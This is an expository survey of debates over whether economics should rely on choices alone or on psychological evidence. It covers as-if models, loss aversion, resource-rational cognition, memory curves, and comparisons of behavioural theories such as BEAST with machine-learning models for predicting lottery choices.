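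This is one successful prediction about an unusual group, and the researchers needed choices both to find the relationship and to check it. The result is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's view that choices are the final test, but it contradicts their claim that only a person's choices can reveal such a parameter. Other results that Camerer cites are weaker, including one in which brain activity improved forecasts of purchases only modestly. In 2015 the blogger Noahpinion could not think of a major success for neuroscience in economics, but credited psychology with real but modest ones, mostly from ideas about limited attention.

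### Are beliefs and preferences real?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choice-based models already contain claims about the mind, because a choice reveals a preference only in combination with a belief. Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. The economist's explanation is that he wants coffee and believes there is none in the office. If a colleague has just filled the office coffee pot without telling him, his walk doesn't show that he prefers Starbucks coffee to office coffee, because he didn't know the office had any.

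One answer is that economists can infer beliefs from choices as well. Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices between bets, provided that these choices obey his axioms. But the derivation also assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person regardless of which event she wins it on, and her choices do not establish this. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further, arguing that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists therefore already use evidence other than choices.

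Dietrich and List (2012), in an earlier version of their paper, report Hausman's view that beliefs and desires are part of ordinary reality, like tables and chairs. They agree that beliefs and desires are real but think an argument is needed to persuade a sceptic, and they draw one from the practice of other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, yet their theories are about how people lived. A theory can be about something other than its evidence, so even if choices were the only evidence in economics, its theories could still be about minds. The evidence available to a science can also change, since microscopes and particle detectors let us observe things that earlier scientists had only postulated. If the simplest well-confirmed explanation of what people do refers to beliefs and preferences, we have the same kind of reason to accept that they exist as we have for electrons.

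This is a good reason to reject the rule that two theories with the same implications for choice must be the same theory, but it gives less support to any particular utility function. Physicists believe in electrons because theories that include them have succeeded in a huge range of experiments, and expected utility theory has no comparable record. A person can have real preferences that no utility function of the usual form describes.

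Dietrich and List nevertheless side with Gul and Pesendorfer against the more radical neuroeconomists. They argue that the mind is distinct from the brain, and that explanations based on neurons need not replace those based on beliefs and desires. An economist can therefore accept that the amygdala is irrelevant to most of economics without ignoring what Franz believed about the coffee.

### As-if models in behavioural economics

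Berg and Gigerenzer think that behavioural economists have inherited Friedman's defence, despite setting out to make economics more realistic. To follow prospect theory literally, a person would have to apply its whole formula to every lottery on offer and pick the one with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer see little evidence that people do this and considerable evidence against it.

They describe prospect theory as the latest step in a long programme of repairs. Mathematicians once thought that a rational person should maximise expected winnings, but nobody would pay very much to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected winnings are infinite. Daniel Bernoulli kept the weighted sum and replaced money with its logarithm. When Allais's problem threatened expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky again kept the weighted sum, but transformed the probabilities as well.

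Berg and Gigerenzer say the same of two other well-known models. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explain generosity by adding terms to the utility function for being ahead of others and for being behind them. David Laibson explains impulsiveness with one extra parameter that reduces the weight of everything after the present. Adding parameters never worsens a model's best fit to existing data, so a better fit is weak evidence for the expanded model. The proper test is whether the same parameter values predict new data. According to Binmore and Shaked, whom Berg and Gigerenzer cite, Fehr and Schmidt used inconsistent values for different data sets.

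The criticism that prospect theory merely fits data is too harsh, because the theory's main patterns reappeared in 19 countries. The criticism is stronger when it concerns mental processes. Oprea found the same apparent probability weighting in tasks that involved no risk, which suggests that the weighting curve describes the results of a process that the theory gets wrong. This would not trouble Gul and Pesendorfer, who allow a psychological idea to inspire a formula that economists then test on choices alone. It is a problem for anyone who uses such a formula and also claims to have explained how people decide.

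### A mug or six dollars

Two models can fit the same choices but describe the person differently. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of loss aversion in which the reference point is what a person expects to end up with. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* analyses a version in which a person can choose an option if, once she expects it, she would not prefer another.

Suppose a woman values a mug at 5 dollars, a gain relative to her expectations adds its value a second time, and a loss subtracts twice its value. If she expects to get the mug, taking 6 dollars instead is worth 6 for the money, plus 6 for the gain, minus 10 for losing the mug.

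| She expects to leave with | Value of the mug | Value of 6 dollars | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug | 5 | 2 | The mug |
| 6 dollars | −2 | 6 | 6 dollars |

Either choice is therefore possible, and the same is true for any sum between about 3.34 and 7.50 dollars. An economist who sees her sometimes take the mug and sometimes the money could offer a simpler account, in which she finds the mug exactly as good as any sum in that range. Her preferences would still be complete, but they would violate transitivity, because she finds the mug as good as 4 dollars and as good as 7, yet prefers 7 dollars to 4. According to the slides, whatever choices the loss-aversion model allows, some complete ranking of pairs in general allows too, and vice versa, so the two models are equivalent by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard.

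Now suppose the experimenter words the offer differently for two groups. One group hears "this mug is yours, and you may exchange it for 6 dollars", and the other hears "these 6 dollars are yours, and you may exchange them for this mug". If the wording changes what people expect to take home, the loss-aversion model predicts that most of the first group will keep the mug and most of the second will keep the money. The simpler account allows either choice in both groups and doesn't predict a difference.

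Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that this is a new prediction about choices, so choices can test it and their dilemma survives. That is correct, but it shows that "the same choices" meant the same choices in the situations the economist had thought to describe. They could also treat the two wordings as different options. A plain ranking would then fit the new results as well, but only after somebody had collected them. Redescribing outcomes in the same way can rescue expected utility theory from Allais's problem.

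Response times could also separate the models, if we add the assumption that she, like people generally, takes longer to decide when the options are close in value. For a woman who expects the mug, the mug's advantage under loss aversion shrinks from 7 when the offer is 4 dollars to 3 at 6 dollars and 1 at 7 dollars. She should hesitate more as the offer rises, and a buyer who timed her refusals could guess that she would soon accept. On the simpler account, all three offers are exact ties, so she has no reason to slow down. Neither model includes response times, and an economist may decline to add an assumption about them.

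### Markets, new situations and advice

For many purposes economists can do without such evidence. They often want to know how a large group will respond to a small change in familiar conditions, such as a slightly higher price. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book that defends mainstream economics, argues that these models have to be simple, because nobody could work out what happens when many people interact if each person were represented by a detailed model of the brain. People also use paper and computers for important decisions, so much of the calculation happens outside their heads. Camerer himself grants that treating a firm as a combination of labour and capital is a gross simplification that works well for estimating an industry's supply. Averaging over a large group also helps, because independent errors tend to cancel, though shared biases do not.

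Camerer cites a study in which diners who drank alcohol left tips about two percentage points higher, for instance 15 percent of the bill instead of 13. A manager who knows how many tables usually order wine can use this to forecast tips without knowing why drinkers tip more. But she does need to know why if she is considering giving every table a free glass. Drinking may make people generous, or generous people may be more inclined to drink, and the free wine would raise tips only in the first case.

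Camerer points out that there may be no relevant record of choices for a new product, and Robert Lucas warned in his critique of policy forecasts that even a long record may mislead once the policy changes. A change of name can also make past choices a poor guide. When newspapers began to write "mad cow disease" instead of "bovine spongiform encephalopathy", people ate less beef. A demand model based on prices and incomes would not have predicted this. An economist could say afterwards that the new name had conveyed information, but Camerer thinks it more likely that the name caught people's attention and frightened them. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a name that only conveys information should have no effect on shoppers who already know that both names refer to the same disease.

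Models of rational choice can sometimes predict behaviour in a new situation better than past behaviour can. According to *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, there were around 18 aircraft hijackings a year in the 1990s, and most ended peacefully, so crews and passengers were advised to cooperate. On 11 September 2001 the passengers and crew of United Airlines Flight 93 attacked their hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began. Someone who knew only about earlier hijackings would have expected the passengers to stay in their seats. The book presents the attack as rational adjustment, and it probably was, but that explanation depends on what the passengers had learned about the other aircraft from telephone calls.

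The as-if defence is weakest when someone asks for advice. Suppose the woman who expected the mug turns down 7 dollars for it. On the simpler account, the mug and the money are equally good for her, so an adviser has no reason to object. Kőszegi and Rabin suspect that people give too much weight to the feeling of loss because they overlook how quickly it passes. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, the mug will soon be worth 5 dollars to her again and she should have taken the money. Her choices fit both accounts, so telling a mistake from a preference requires assumptions about how she decides.

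Gul and Pesendorfer can still define her welfare by her choices, and no experiment can prove a definition false. But, as Noahpinion objects, adopting that definition is a value judgement, just as measuring welfare by happiness would be. The definition also doesn't answer her question if she wants to know whether she will be glad next week that she kept the mug.

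## Can a theory of limited rationality be derived without experiments?

To tell the mug owner's mistakes from her preferences, an adviser needs an account of how she decides. Experiments can provide one, but some cognitive scientists start by asking what problem a mental ability has to solve. They then work out the best solution for someone with limited time and memory, and use it as a first guess about what people do. If such guesses were reliable, a modeller could derive people's errors as well as their good choices, and would need experiments only to check the results.

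### Marr's three levels

The approach relies on the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which any system that processes information can be described. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example, a cash register, adds prices at the computational level because addition gives the right bill whatever order the goods arrive in. At the algorithmic level it adds digits from right to left, carrying where needed, and at the implementation level it consists of gears or circuits.

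Expected utility theory, if we read it as psychology, belongs to the computational level, since it defines the best choice without describing how anyone finds it. Psychologists have mostly worked at the algorithmic level, which is difficult because infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*. For example, a cash register that counted up one penny at a time would print the same totals as one that carried digits. A customer could tell them apart by timing them, since the first would be slower with large bills, but only if she had already thought of both designs.

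### Rational analysis

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned Marr's computational level into a procedure, which he called rational analysis. The modeller states the goal of a mental ability, describes the environment it is adapted to, and adds as few assumptions as possible about its limits. The modeller then derives the best behaviour from these, compares it with published data, and revises the assumptions if the two disagree.

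Anderson expected this to work because evolution and learning have had a long time to fit the mind to its surroundings. Friedman gave the same kind of reason for trusting the billiard player's practice. It has some support, since people come close to the optimum in many tasks of perception and movement. The relevant environment is the one people live in, which may differ from a laboratory. A rational analysis can therefore explain an apparent error by showing that the same behaviour works well outside the experiment.

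### Why forgetting follows a curve

Memory looks like a poor candidate for the optimum, since everybody forgets things. But nobody could keep a lifetime of memories equally close to hand. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), argue that the best a memory system can do is to make most available whatever is most likely to be needed. Let p be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, G the gain from retrieving it, and C the cost of examining one memory. The best search takes memories in order of p and stops when

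p·G < C.

If the benefit of retrieving the right name is a hundred times the effort of examining one memory, the search should stop once p, the probability that the next memory holds the name, drops below 1 percent. This may be why someone fails to recall a name they last used ten years ago.

The rule doesn't determine how fast p falls while a memory goes unused. Anderson had earlier filled this gap with a mathematical model of library loans, and Herbert Simon objected that the predictions came from such auxiliary assumptions. Anderson and Schooler therefore measured the environment directly. They counted the words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days, the words people spoke to children, and the senders of the e-mails Anderson received over nearly five years. They treated each appearance of a word or sender as a demand on somebody's memory. For the headlines, they took 100-day stretches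 and recorded how often a word with a given history appeared on day 101.

The odds of reappearing fell with the time since the last appearance, in proportion to that time raised to a power of about −0.73 for headlines, −0.77 for speech and −0.83 for e-mail. A curve of this kind drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Hermann Ebbinghaus had found the same shape in memory in 1885, when he learned lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how much effort he saved in relearning them. His percentage saving after T hours was close to

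47.6 · T^(−0.126)

which gives 48 percent after an hour, 32 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. If he had lost a constant fraction of what was left every hour, as a radioactive substance does, a drop from 48 to 32 percent in the first day would have left almost nothing after a month.

The exponents for headlines and for Ebbinghaus's memory are far apart, which the theory allows. Anderson and Schooler predicted only the shape of the curve, because the relation between the odds of needing a memory and the speed or accuracy of recall depends on other quantities that they did not measure.

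People who study an item twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two study sessions were close together, but do better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Memory theorists had struggled to explain this together with the curves for practice and forgetting. The headlines also show this reversal. A name that appeared on two successive days two months ago probably belonged to a passing story, while one that appeared at wide intervals is more likely to return.

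This derivation used a lot of data, but none of it came from experiments on memory. Those experiments produced the curves that the derivation was meant to explain, and Anderson and Schooler knew the curves in advance. They believe that memory is structured as it is because of how the environment is structured, but they concede that a sceptic could still call the match a coincidence.

### Adding the cost of thinking

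Anderson's procedure keeps assumptions about mental limits to a minimum. For many decisions, though, finding the exact optimum would take more computation than any brain could manage, so a model without serious limits describes nobody. Lieder and Griffiths put the limits inside the optimisation and call the result resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Call any procedure for reaching a decision, however crude, a heuristic h. The best heuristic is

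h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result) | s, h, environment] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

where H is the set of heuristics the person's brain can run and s is the situation, including what the person already believes. The first term is the expected utility of the decision that h leads to. The second is the expected cost of reaching it, which depends on the time t that h takes, the mental resources ρ that it ties up, and the value λ of using those resources for something else.

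People don't have to solve this formula to choose, since solving it would take more thought than the choice itself. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have done most of the optimising and left people with simple rules that are close to optimal. They think it is too early to know how close, and they offer the formula as a tool for building models, not as a finished theory of the mind. These models describe steps and predict how long they take, so process data can be evidence against them, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer would accept only choices as evidence.

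### How many samples to take

Suppose a person compares two options by imagining how things might turn out. Each imagined outcome, or sample, points to the better option with probability 0.7, and the majority decides. Only odd numbers of samples matter here, because two samples with ties settled by a coin toss are no more accurate than one. With three samples, the person chooses correctly if all three or exactly two of them point the right way:

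0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 0.837 for five samples. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, we can subtract the penalty for taking the samples from these figures.

| Samples | Correct choices | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.01 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 0.787 |

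Of the three options, taking one sample is best at the higher cost and taking five is best at the lower. Going from one sample to three raises the chance of being right by 0.084, so the two extra samples are worthwhile only if each costs less than 0.042. The theory therefore implies that people should think longer when the cost per sample is low or the stakes are high. But whether a particular person should stop after one sample depends on the cost, which somebody has to measure.

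Some penalties and limits are easy to measure. Lieder and Griffiths describe work by Howes and colleagues, who predicted how many items a person would memorise from the penalty for an error, the person's memory capacity and the time needed to look up a forgotten item. It is less obvious how much a person wants to avoid mental effort. Researchers can try to infer this from behaviour, but they then have to know what the person was trying to achieve.

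The modeller also needs to know which procedures people can run. Suppose the person in the example can stop as soon as two samples agree, and takes a third only to break a tie. Accuracy is still 78.4 percent, but the average number of samples falls from three to 2.42. At the higher rate of 0.05 per sample, the net value is 0.663, slightly better than taking one sample, so the best policy still depends on whether people can stop early.

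In 2014, Vul and colleagues made a similar calculation that counted the time spent on mental simulation. They calculated how many simulations per decision would bring the most reward over a long series of decisions. The best number was very small, and it was one whenever carrying out an action took at most three times as long as simulating it.

Their result may explain a habit called probability matching. Suppose exactly one of two buttons pays on each trial, and it is the left one 70 percent of the time. Pressing left every time wins on 70 percent of trials. People often press left only about 70 percent of the time, which wins on 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 58 percent. Someone who wants the money every time would still do this if they imagined a single outcome on each trial and acted on it. The model also implies that people should imagine more outcomes when more money is at stake, and in experiments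 people do move towards always pressing the better button as the payments rise. Lieder and Griffiths call the agreement qualitative because it concerns the direction of the change, not its size.

### Starting from the procedures people use

In the 1950s Simon started from the mind's limits, arguing that a sensible strategy has to suit both those limits and the environment, an idea known as bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A person offered seven gambles who wants to win at least 5 dollars may stop at the second because all its payoffs lie between 5.50 and 9.75 dollars, without looking at the other five. She doesn't need to work out whether further search would be worth the effort. Simon and Allen Newell also recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote computer programs that followed the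 same steps, so their models began with process data.

Gerd Gigerenzer, whose complaint about as-if models came up earlier, worked with colleagues to extend Simon's programme by studying which simple heuristics work in which real environments. A person can use one of them, take-the-best, to judge which of two cities is larger. She considers the most reliable clue first, which might be whether a city has a team in the top football league. If the clue favours one city, she picks that city and ignores everything else she knows. Otherwise she moves to the next clue. Simple rules like this can do better than methods that use far more information, but whether they do depends on how the clues relate to the answers in the world, so Gigerenzer's group has to measure that relationship too.

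The two programmes agree on much but disagree about where to get hypotheses. Lieder and Griffiths argue that researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. The optimisation formula offers a way to choose among them. For instance, Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. But Simon had described satisficing half a century earlier, so this derivation is less impressive than one that finds a new strategy.

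At least one new heuristic was derived before anyone observed people using it. Lieder and colleagues (2017) programmed a computer to find the best strategy for choosing among several bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. For problems with small stakes and one outcome much more likely than the others, the program returned a heuristic that nobody had described. The participant uncovers what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, recorded clicks showed that people used this heuristic specifically in the problems for which it was optimal. The discovery is modest, since the heuristic combines parts of satisficing and take-the-best.

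### The objection that these models can fit anything

The best-known criticism of theory-first cognitive science is *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011). It concerns Bayesian models, which are close relatives of rational analysis. In these models, a person starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and updates it by the rules of probability. Jones and Love compare Bayesian modelling with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. They object that too little constrains the models, because modellers seldom measure the environment they assume and make little use of process data.

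A modeller can explain many different answers as rational by choosing the right prior. Suppose a woman sees a coin land heads eight times in ten and puts its chance of heads at 65 percent. Her answer is rational if her prior was equivalent to having already seen five heads and five tails, since (8 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) is 0.65. An answer of 75 percent would be rational with a prior of one head and one tail, and 55 percent would be rational with a prior of twenty-five of each. A prior can be found for each of these answers, so finding one that fits is no evidence that she reasons this way.

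Resource-rational models add costs that a modeller can adjust in the same way. If someone in the sampling example stops after one sample, the modeller can make that optimal by setting the cost at 0.05 per sample, and if she takes five, by setting it at 0.02. Different costs can also fit the same behaviour. At 0.03 per sample, the best choice is to take three samples if each is right 70 percent of the time, but only one if each is right 60 percent of the time. An observer who sees her stop after one therefore can't tell whether the cost per sample is high or the samples are inaccurate.

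A modeller can also adjust the goal. Lieder and Griffiths note that rational models have explained some biases by showing that participants were pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. These explanations may well be right, but rational analysis starts from a goal, and a modeller who is free to revise it can make almost any behaviour look optimal. A model with the wrong goal and a cost chosen to fit the behaviour may still predict well in familiar conditions.

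The published replies mostly concern what Bayesian modellers do. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues answer that nobody holds the position under attack. They say that the field cares about algorithms and neural circuits, pays close attention to the structure of the environment, and compares rival models rigorously. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, Gopnik presents her research as a theory about mechanisms. She proposes that children have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one of the ways they learn them from evidence. This claim goes well beyond the computational level, so experiments on how children learn can test it.

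These replies answer the charge of ignoring mechanisms better than the charge of flexibility. Anderson's procedure and Lieder and Griffiths's both include revising a model after a failed prediction. But the revised prior and costs then have to predict new data, as do the extra parameters of behavioural economics. If the woman with the coin really started from the equivalent of five heads and five tails, she should put the chance of heads at about 77 percent after seeing eighty heads in a hundred tosses. If she says 65 percent again, that prior is wrong. Economists have also begun to measure how wide a range of results a model could have fitted.

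Where researchers have worked out the optimum, people do not always reach it. In one common task, participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn more by balancing speed against accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues calculated in 2006 how much evidence a participant should collect before answering. People collect more than that, so they decide more slowly than is optimal. A modeller could still treat this behaviour as optimal by assuming that people especially dislike being wrong, but would then need separate evidence that they do. In studies of planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time spent on it, but followed the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time.

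New data have also tested the theory of memory, with mixed results. The theory assumes that a memory's history of use and its fit with the present context contribute independently to the odds that a person needs it, but *Recency and Context* reports four experiments with results inconsistent with this assumption. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) analysed much larger records of the environment than earlier studies had, using the words in tweets from popular sources and in Reddit comments. The statistics agreed with those of the earlier studies, but none of the existing mathematical models of memory that it tested predicted the detailed patterns well. A new model, based on the one Anderson had adapted from library loans, did better both on these records and on a wide range of memory experiments. It depends heavily on the span of time over which an item keeps occurring, a variable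 the researchers discovered while searching the new data.

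## Do theories or data-trained models predict choices better?

A modeller who revises a model after seeing the results can fit almost any behaviour, so a fairer test is to predict choices not used to build the model. Researchers have used this test to compare theories with data-trained models, which are flexible statistical models, such as neural networks, fitted to human choices with few assumptions about the mind. Most comparisons so far concern choices between lotteries. When the data covered a few hundred problems, good theories predicted far better than models trained on the data alone. With thousands of problems, the data-trained models predicted better, although some of the most accurate models also used a theory.

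### How close a theory comes to the best possible prediction

Even the best theory that uses only a lottery's prizes and odds will make errors, because it must make the same prediction for everyone and people value the same lottery differently. Suppose half of a group value a lottery at 40 dollars and the other half at 60. The best single prediction is 50 dollars, which misses each person by 10 dollars and has an average squared error of 100. A theory that predicts 53 dollars has an error of 109, which looks poor but is close to the lowest possible error.

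Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a score that takes the limit into account:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) ÷ (E_naive − E_best)

Here E_naive is the error of some crude rule, and E_best is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same information. If the crude rule in the example predicts 60 dollars, its error is 200, and the theory's completeness is (200 − 109) ÷ (200 − 100), or 91 percent.

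They applied the score to 8,906 valuations by 179 students in Zurich, who all considered the same 50 two-outcome lotteries. The crude rule predicted that students would value each lottery at its expected value. They estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average valuation other students gave the same lottery.

| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
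| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory (1992 version) | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility theory hardly improves on expected value because the utility function that fits best is almost a straight line. For these lotteries, prospect theory removes nearly all the error that any formula based on prizes and odds could remove. A much better forecast would need other facts, such as how long a student took to answer or how the same student valued other lotteries.

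Some theories have much more room for improvement. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked online workers to invent sequences of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. The better of two theories about how people misjudge randomness was only 24 percent complete. The score also depends on which problems the experimenters choose. The theory that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason was 68 percent complete for first moves in one set of games, and 97 percent complete in games where one move was far better than the others against an opponent who plays at random.

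### Could the theory have fitted anything?

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit most patterns. Liang describes a companion measure from 2023, restrictiveness, that tests for this. Researchers generate random valuations, fit the theory's parameters to them as closely as possible, and record the remaining error. They repeat this many times and divide the average error by that of a simple baseline rule. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random valuations no better than the baseline scores 1.

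On two-outcome lotteries, prospect theory scores only 0.28, which means it can remove nearly three quarters of the baseline's error even when the valuations are random numbers. Its 95 percent completeness for the Zurich students is therefore weak evidence that they weighed probabilities as the theory describes, though it is still useful for forecasting. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so accurate predictions for those lotteries would be better evidence for it.

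### How BEAST works

The theory that has done best in recent contests with more complicated lotteries is BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which grew out of research on learning from experience. Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and others developed it around a prediction competition in 2015. They say it assumes that people doubt the odds they read, use those odds to recall similar situations, and try to do what worked best there.

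A person in the model first estimates each option's expected value. She then imagines a few outcomes and averages them for each option. Finally she adds the average to the estimate and picks the option with the higher total, subject to some random error. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, write the rule for choosing A over B as

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

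where BEV is the best estimate of an option's expected value, ST is the average of the imagined outcomes, and e is the error. The error is smaller when the choice is trivial, for instance because one option is plainly better.

She can imagine outcomes with any of four "sampling tools". The table shows each one applied to a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points.

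| Sampling tool | How she imagines an outcome | Effect in this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | By the actual odds | The gamble pays more four times in five |
| Equal weighting | As if every outcome were equally likely | The gamble pays more only half the time |
| Sign | Counting only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss | The certain option always gives a gain, the gamble only sometimes |
| Pessimistic | With a bias towards the worst outcome | The gamble pays nothing |

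If she imagines two outcomes with the unbiased tool and the gamble pays both times, its total is 3.2 + 4 = 7.2, compared with 3 + 3 = 6 for the certain points, so she gambles unless the error reverses the order. If one outcome comes from the pessimistic tool instead, the gamble's total falls to 3.2 + 2 = 5.2 and she probably takes the certain points. The model can therefore produce an apparent preference for certainty without a curve for weighting probabilities.

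### The prediction competitions

The 2015 competition, known as CPC15, included the problems that originally motivated prospect theory and others with feedback or unknown odds. Entrants received some of the results and had to predict how often people would choose each option in new problems. According to Erev and colleagues, attempts to build on prospect theory's assumptions failed, and all the leading entries built on BEAST. The organisers had presented BEAST as a baseline model, which must have made it an attractive starting point.

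Standard machine-learning methods did very badly on the same problems without a theory. Bourgin and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0099 for BEAST, so its predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Four common methods that were given only each problem's payoffs and odds were off by 23 to 28 points.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC18, a larger competition that the organisers held in 2018. Entrants could study 210 problems, and the organisers kept back another 60 until everyone had submitted their code. Participants in the experiments, most of them students, made 25 choices in each problem. They got no feedback on the first five, but after each later choice they learned what both options had paid. Entrants had to predict the average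 choices in each block of five.

The organisers ranked entries by squared error, which they also converted into an "equivalent number of observations", the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. Suppose 60 percent of people choose a gamble and a model predicts 70 percent. Its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. The share who choose the gamble in a random sample of n people has an average squared error of 0.6 · 0.4 ÷ n, which is also 0.01 when n is 24, so the model's equivalent number of observations is 24.

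Forty-six teams registered and submitted 20 entries in time.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of BEAST and machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Purely behavioural model based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The winning team used gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were BEAST's predictions and measures based on BEAST's separate mechanisms, such as which option was more likely to pay more. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of input, the predictions got worse. But the algorithm corrected the theory only modestly, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. Its lead over the purely behavioural model could easily be due to chance, but it predicted significantly better than the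 theory-free entry.

After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on the choices people made before receiving any feedback, which are the choices prospect theory was designed to explain. BEAST was worth about 15 observations, and the 1992 version of prospect theory, with random error added, was worth about 7. This is consistent with the theory's near-perfect completeness in Zurich, because the students there valued one two-outcome lottery at a time, while the competition's participants compared two options, each with up to ten outcomes.

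Predicting individuals' choices proved harder than predicting average choices. In a second part of the competition, entrants knew how 30 people had chosen in 25 problems and had to predict what each of them did in five others. None of the 12 entries beat the organisers' simplest benchmark, which predicted that everyone would do what the average participant had done in the same problem.

*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) tests BEAST against the choices of individual participants. It measures how many of a person's choices can be accounted for by a few rules from a list of simple ones, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is better. For 52.9 percent of 686 participants in the 2018 data, a few rules accounted for more of the choices than they would if BEAST were correct. But the average excess was small, so BEAST may be only slightly wrong about most of these people.

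### What thousands of problems added

The competition's one theory-free entry had only 210 problems to learn from. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trained neural networks on a dataset of 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Mullainathan and Rambachan later searched the same data for anomalies.

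The researchers arranged possible theories in a series of classes, each containing the previous one as a special case, and used a neural network to find the best theory in each. In the first class, a gamble is worth its expected payoff. The second uses the formula of expected utility theory but lets the network learn a utility function of any shape. The third adds a learned curve for weighting probabilities, as in prospect theory. The fourth allows any rule that values a gamble only from its own payoffs and probabilities, and the fifth allows any rule at all, including one in which a gamble's value depends on the alternative. If dropping an assumption improves predictions for new problems, the assumption does not hold in these data.

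Peterson and colleagues counted how often each model favoured the gamble that most participants chose.

| Model | Majority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned utility and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Removing every assumption of expected utility theory beyond a freely chosen utility function therefore adds only 3.4 percentage points. The ranking is similar by squared error, which also takes into account the size of the majority. The largest improvement came from letting one gamble affect the value of the other. In further tests, predictions improved little when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but considerably when it could also depend on those in the competing gamble.

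An unconstrained network doesn't explain why people choose as they do, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the kinds of problem in which its predictions differed most from those of the classic theories. The differences were largest when one gamble was plainly better and when a problem set a likely loss against high uncertainty. They used this finding to design the mixture of theories in the last row of the table.

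The mixture has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that gives small probabilities extra weight. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how the functions are blended for that problem. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model instead assigns it a fixed probability of being chosen. The mixture predicts about as well as the unconstrained network and needs less data. When adjusted to individual participants, it predicted their choices slightly better than prospect theory, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

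Researchers have used data-trained models in the same way to improve a theory of games. Liang describes a study in which an algorithm predicted first moves better than the leading theories. The researchers examined the games in which only the algorithm was right and noticed that people played as if they were averse to risk. After they added risk aversion to one of the theories, it predicted as well as the algorithm.

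### How the ranking changes with the amount of data

In Peterson and colleagues' experiment, the best model depended on the number of problems in the training data. When there were about as many as in earlier experiments, models designed by people tended to beat those the networks had learned. BEAST was the best with small amounts of data, but the unconstrained network overtook it as the data grew. A learned utility function needed about a quarter of the data to outperform every utility function theorists had proposed, and a learned weighting curve needed about a fifth to outperform its proposed counterparts.

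The 1992 version of prospect theory predicted choices better with little data, and the 1979 version did better with more. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets have limited how complicated psychological theories could become. A theorist with only fifty choice problems cannot tell a real exception from chance, so a simple theory may predict best even if the process behind the choices is complicated.

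Collecting more data from the same kind of people does not remove the peculiarities of that group. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the large dataset, which came from online workers, with the 2015 laboratory data by training networks on one and testing them on the other. A network trained on the laboratory data was typically off by 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and by 17 on online ones. A network trained on the online data was off by 11 points on new online problems and by 14 on laboratory ones. The networks had learned their own datasets well, so the two groups of participants must have behaved differently.

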